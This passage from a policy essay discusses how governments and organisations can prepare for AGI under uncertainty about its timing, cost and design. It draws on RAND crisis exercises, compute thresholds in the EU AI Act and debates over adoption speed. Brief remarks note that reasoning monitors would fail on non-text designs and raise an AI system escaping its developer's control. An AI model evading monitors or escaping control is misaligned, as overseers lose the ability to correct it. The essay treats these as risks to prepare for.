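- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
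- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third would make signs easier to see. None of the four yet links specific signs to specific actions, although the UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards. Political agreement is harder. *AI oversight emerges as labs ask, Washington resists* (Linford, 2026) reports that a White House adviser told the UN Security Council in September that the United States "totally rejects" global AI rules. At the time, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for such rules, and Washington and Beijing had opened talks on AI safety. A narrower agreement on reporting may therefore be more realistic than a general one.

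### Keeping options open

It can be worth paying to postpone a choice that is hard to reverse. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that it will need its own one-gigawatt data centre, which costs about $38 billion. If it builds now, it has a 60% chance of wasting the money, an expected loss of $22.8 billion. It could instead spend $1 billion on a site and a grid connection and decide in two years. Ignoring interest and resale value, postponing is better unless a two-year delay would cost more than about $55 billion if the government does need the data centre ((22.8 − 1) ÷ 0.4).

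RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply the same idea to national security in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to leave leaders with as many long-term options as possible. They took inspiration from developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Missile submarines are a familiar example. Because they could survive a surprise attack, neither side had to fire first for fear of losing its weapons.

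Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Both proposals depend on a country being able to survive coming second. Mitre's (2025) testimony to the US Senate, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, described a case in which it might not: AGI suddenly enables one country to find and exploit weaknesses in another's cyber defences. If the first strike were decisive, the country that had kept its options open would lose them all at once. Better cyber defences make that less likely, so the strategy's success depends on how much resilience it builds.

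Regulators can prepare by writing rules that are easy to change. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends treating regulation as provisional, judging it by its effects on the whole system instead of by whether firms followed procedure, and letting institutions adapt it as they see what happens. This is a sensible way to avoid entrenching bad rules. But every review gives companies a new chance to lobby, and a firm planning a data centre for the next decade will want to know which rules will apply.

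Ordinary organisations have cheaper ways to stay flexible. A hospital can sign a short contract with its AI supplier, keep a second supplier ready, and keep some staff able to do the work without either. Bengio and colleagues give a reason to do this even if AGI never comes: a few models now underpin services in many sectors, so one fault can spread through all of them. Switching suppliers may help less than expected, since separately developed models can share weaknesses. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) adds that public bodies have to change their routines, data practices and culture to use AI well. Those changes take longer to make or undo than a contract does.

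Any of these methods can become an excuse for Ord's second error. For example, postponing a data centre is just waiting unless the government has reserved the site and set a date for deciding.

### Rehearsing a crisis

Rehearsals help people find out in advance what they would need. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put participants in the position of senior US officials who must advise the President, in a discussion led by a simulated National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. In it, intelligence agencies first report that China's leaders have decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

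Participants had to judge technical claims from both sides, and wanted the government to be able to do so quickly. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The dispute over definitions can therefore affect what officials do in a crisis, and it would be much better for them to agree on a definition beforehand.

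*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on another exercise in the series. Participants wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan in place before such a crisis. Mitre gave the Senate similar advice, suggesting plans for a loss of control over an AI system and for a surprise Chinese lead.

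An exercise can't show how likely its scenario is, and a vivid one may make people overestimate that likelihood. The designers also choose what goes wrong, so officials who have practised for a Chinese moonshot may be slow to recognise a crisis that begins with a small company or a leaked model. Running many different scenarios helps, but only if somebody then fixes the gaps they reveal, such as the lack of a government response plan.

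### What the price changes

If AGI costs hundreds of billions of dollars to train, only a few companies and governments can build it, and they will find it hard to do so secretly. Lenders, chip makers and grid operators notice a customer who wants several gigawatts of computing. Governments can then require developers to report large training runs in advance, inspect the sites and negotiate with the handful of developers involved. The Two Moonshots scenario relies on this, since intelligence agencies have a fair chance of spotting a $200 billion programme but would probably miss one that cost $200 million.

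If AGI is cheap, many groups can build it, and monitoring large purchases of compute won't stop them. Planners then have to assume that some will be careless or hostile, and focus on limiting the damage through secure software, spare capacity in essential services and fast detection of attacks. RAND research on AI competition suggests that if incidents are frequent, the ability to withstand them could give a company or country a strategic advantage as well as make it safer.

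The price of running AGI matters separately from the price of training it.

| | Cheap to run | Expensive to run |
|---|---|---|
| **Expensive to train** | A few developers serve everyone. Rules for developers can work, but jobs and services may change quickly. | A few developers and rich customers have it. Large projects are visible, and concentrated power is a major worry. |
| **Cheap to train** | Almost anyone can build and use it. Resilience matters most. | Many can build it, but few can use it on a large scale. Governments should watch the compute that runs models as well as the compute that trains them. |

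AGI probably won't stay with its first developer, because better chips and algorithms could make an expensive system cheap to train within a few years. Theft of a finished model could shorten that delay. Controls on compute are therefore best seen as a way to slow AGI's spread, and they achieve little if nobody uses the extra time to build resilience.

### What the design changes

Many current rules are based on the assumption that the systems trained with the most compute will be the most dangerous. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Bengio and colleagues point out that such thresholds already work less well for LLMs, because developers can improve a model by letting it compute for longer when people use it.

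An AGI with a different design could fall below the compute thresholds. Cotra's rough estimate for a human lifetime, 10²⁴ operations, is a tenth of the European threshold. If someone found a method that learned as efficiently as a person, the first AGI might not reach that threshold. The networks of specialised agents that Liao and colleagues propose raise a similar problem, since each agent could fall below a threshold that the whole system would exceed.

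Other safeguards depend on the design too. If a system keeps learning after release, a test before release provides little evidence of what it will be able to do a year later. Monitors that read an LLM's written reasoning would have nothing to read in a planner that works with embeddings. Data centres depend less on the design, because most rival designs are also neural networks and could run on the same chips, although a very efficient one might leave many of those chips idle.

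The capability-based definitions that the Federation of American Scientists recommends would apply to any AI design. But a developer knows a model's training compute before training starts, and can measure its abilities only afterwards. It makes sense to use both, testing a system early if its training compute is high and basing any restrictions on its measured abilities. Regulators should also set a date for reviewing the compute threshold. Incident reporting, cyber defence and crisis exercises are good measures to start with while researchers still disagree, because they need little or no change if LLMs turn out to be the wrong basis for AGI.

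### Disagreements about how to prepare

Some people think most work should assume early arrival. They argue that later researchers will have better tools and more warning, so today's effort matters most if AGI arrives before those researchers can help. In the hedging example, with the other numbers unchanged, early arrival gets more than half the budget only if effort there is worth over five times as much as effort in the late case, instead of three times. If the multiple stays at three, a chance of early arrival of about 29% is also enough, provided the other two cases are equally likely.

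Many forecasters now put the chance of AGI arriving within a few years far above 29%, so the conclusion follows for them, but it doesn't justify ignoring later dates. If the chance of early arrival is 50%, the same method allocates about 71% of the budget to early arrival and 29% to later dates. The argument is also weaker for a whole society than for one person, who may be suited to only one kind of work.

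Testing models, reporting incidents, securing networks and agreeing on international rules are worth doing whenever AGI might arrive, which is why people with very different timelines could agree on a list in the Capitol. Disputes about the exact year shouldn't delay any of this work. But the date still affects how much to spend, which steps come first and whether a government has time to follow its normal procedures, as the players in RAND's exercise found.

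We also probably don't know all the steps needed to prepare. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. If the missing methods need years of research, AGI would be far more dangerous if it arrived early than if it arrived late. Governments might then have to consider slowing development, which most lists of no-regret measures don't include.

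The most sceptical position is that AI will spread slowly, as steam power and electricity did. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it a "normal technology". A background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' meeting sets out their view alongside the expectation of an intelligence explosion. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to change their buildings and working methods. Offices may likewise need years to reorganise around AI, however capable it becomes. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues on similar grounds that the United States should prepare for a long effort to spread AI through its economy instead of racing to AGI. If AI does spread slowly, training workers and helping firms to adopt it deserve more attention than emergency powers.

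The evidence so far on how quickly people and companies adopt AI is mixed. Bengio and colleagues found that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, with more than half the population using it in some countries and probably under a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. However, using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company, and AI's effect on employment has been small. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect more time to change taxes, schools and labour law.

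Slow adoption of AI across the economy is a much weaker reason to postpone security measures than to postpone economic ones. A criminal with a capable model doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a procurement committee, and an AI system that escapes its developer's control could do harm before most firms have adopted the technology. A government could therefore expect AI to change the economy slowly and still prepare its hospitals and power grids in case AGI arrives early.
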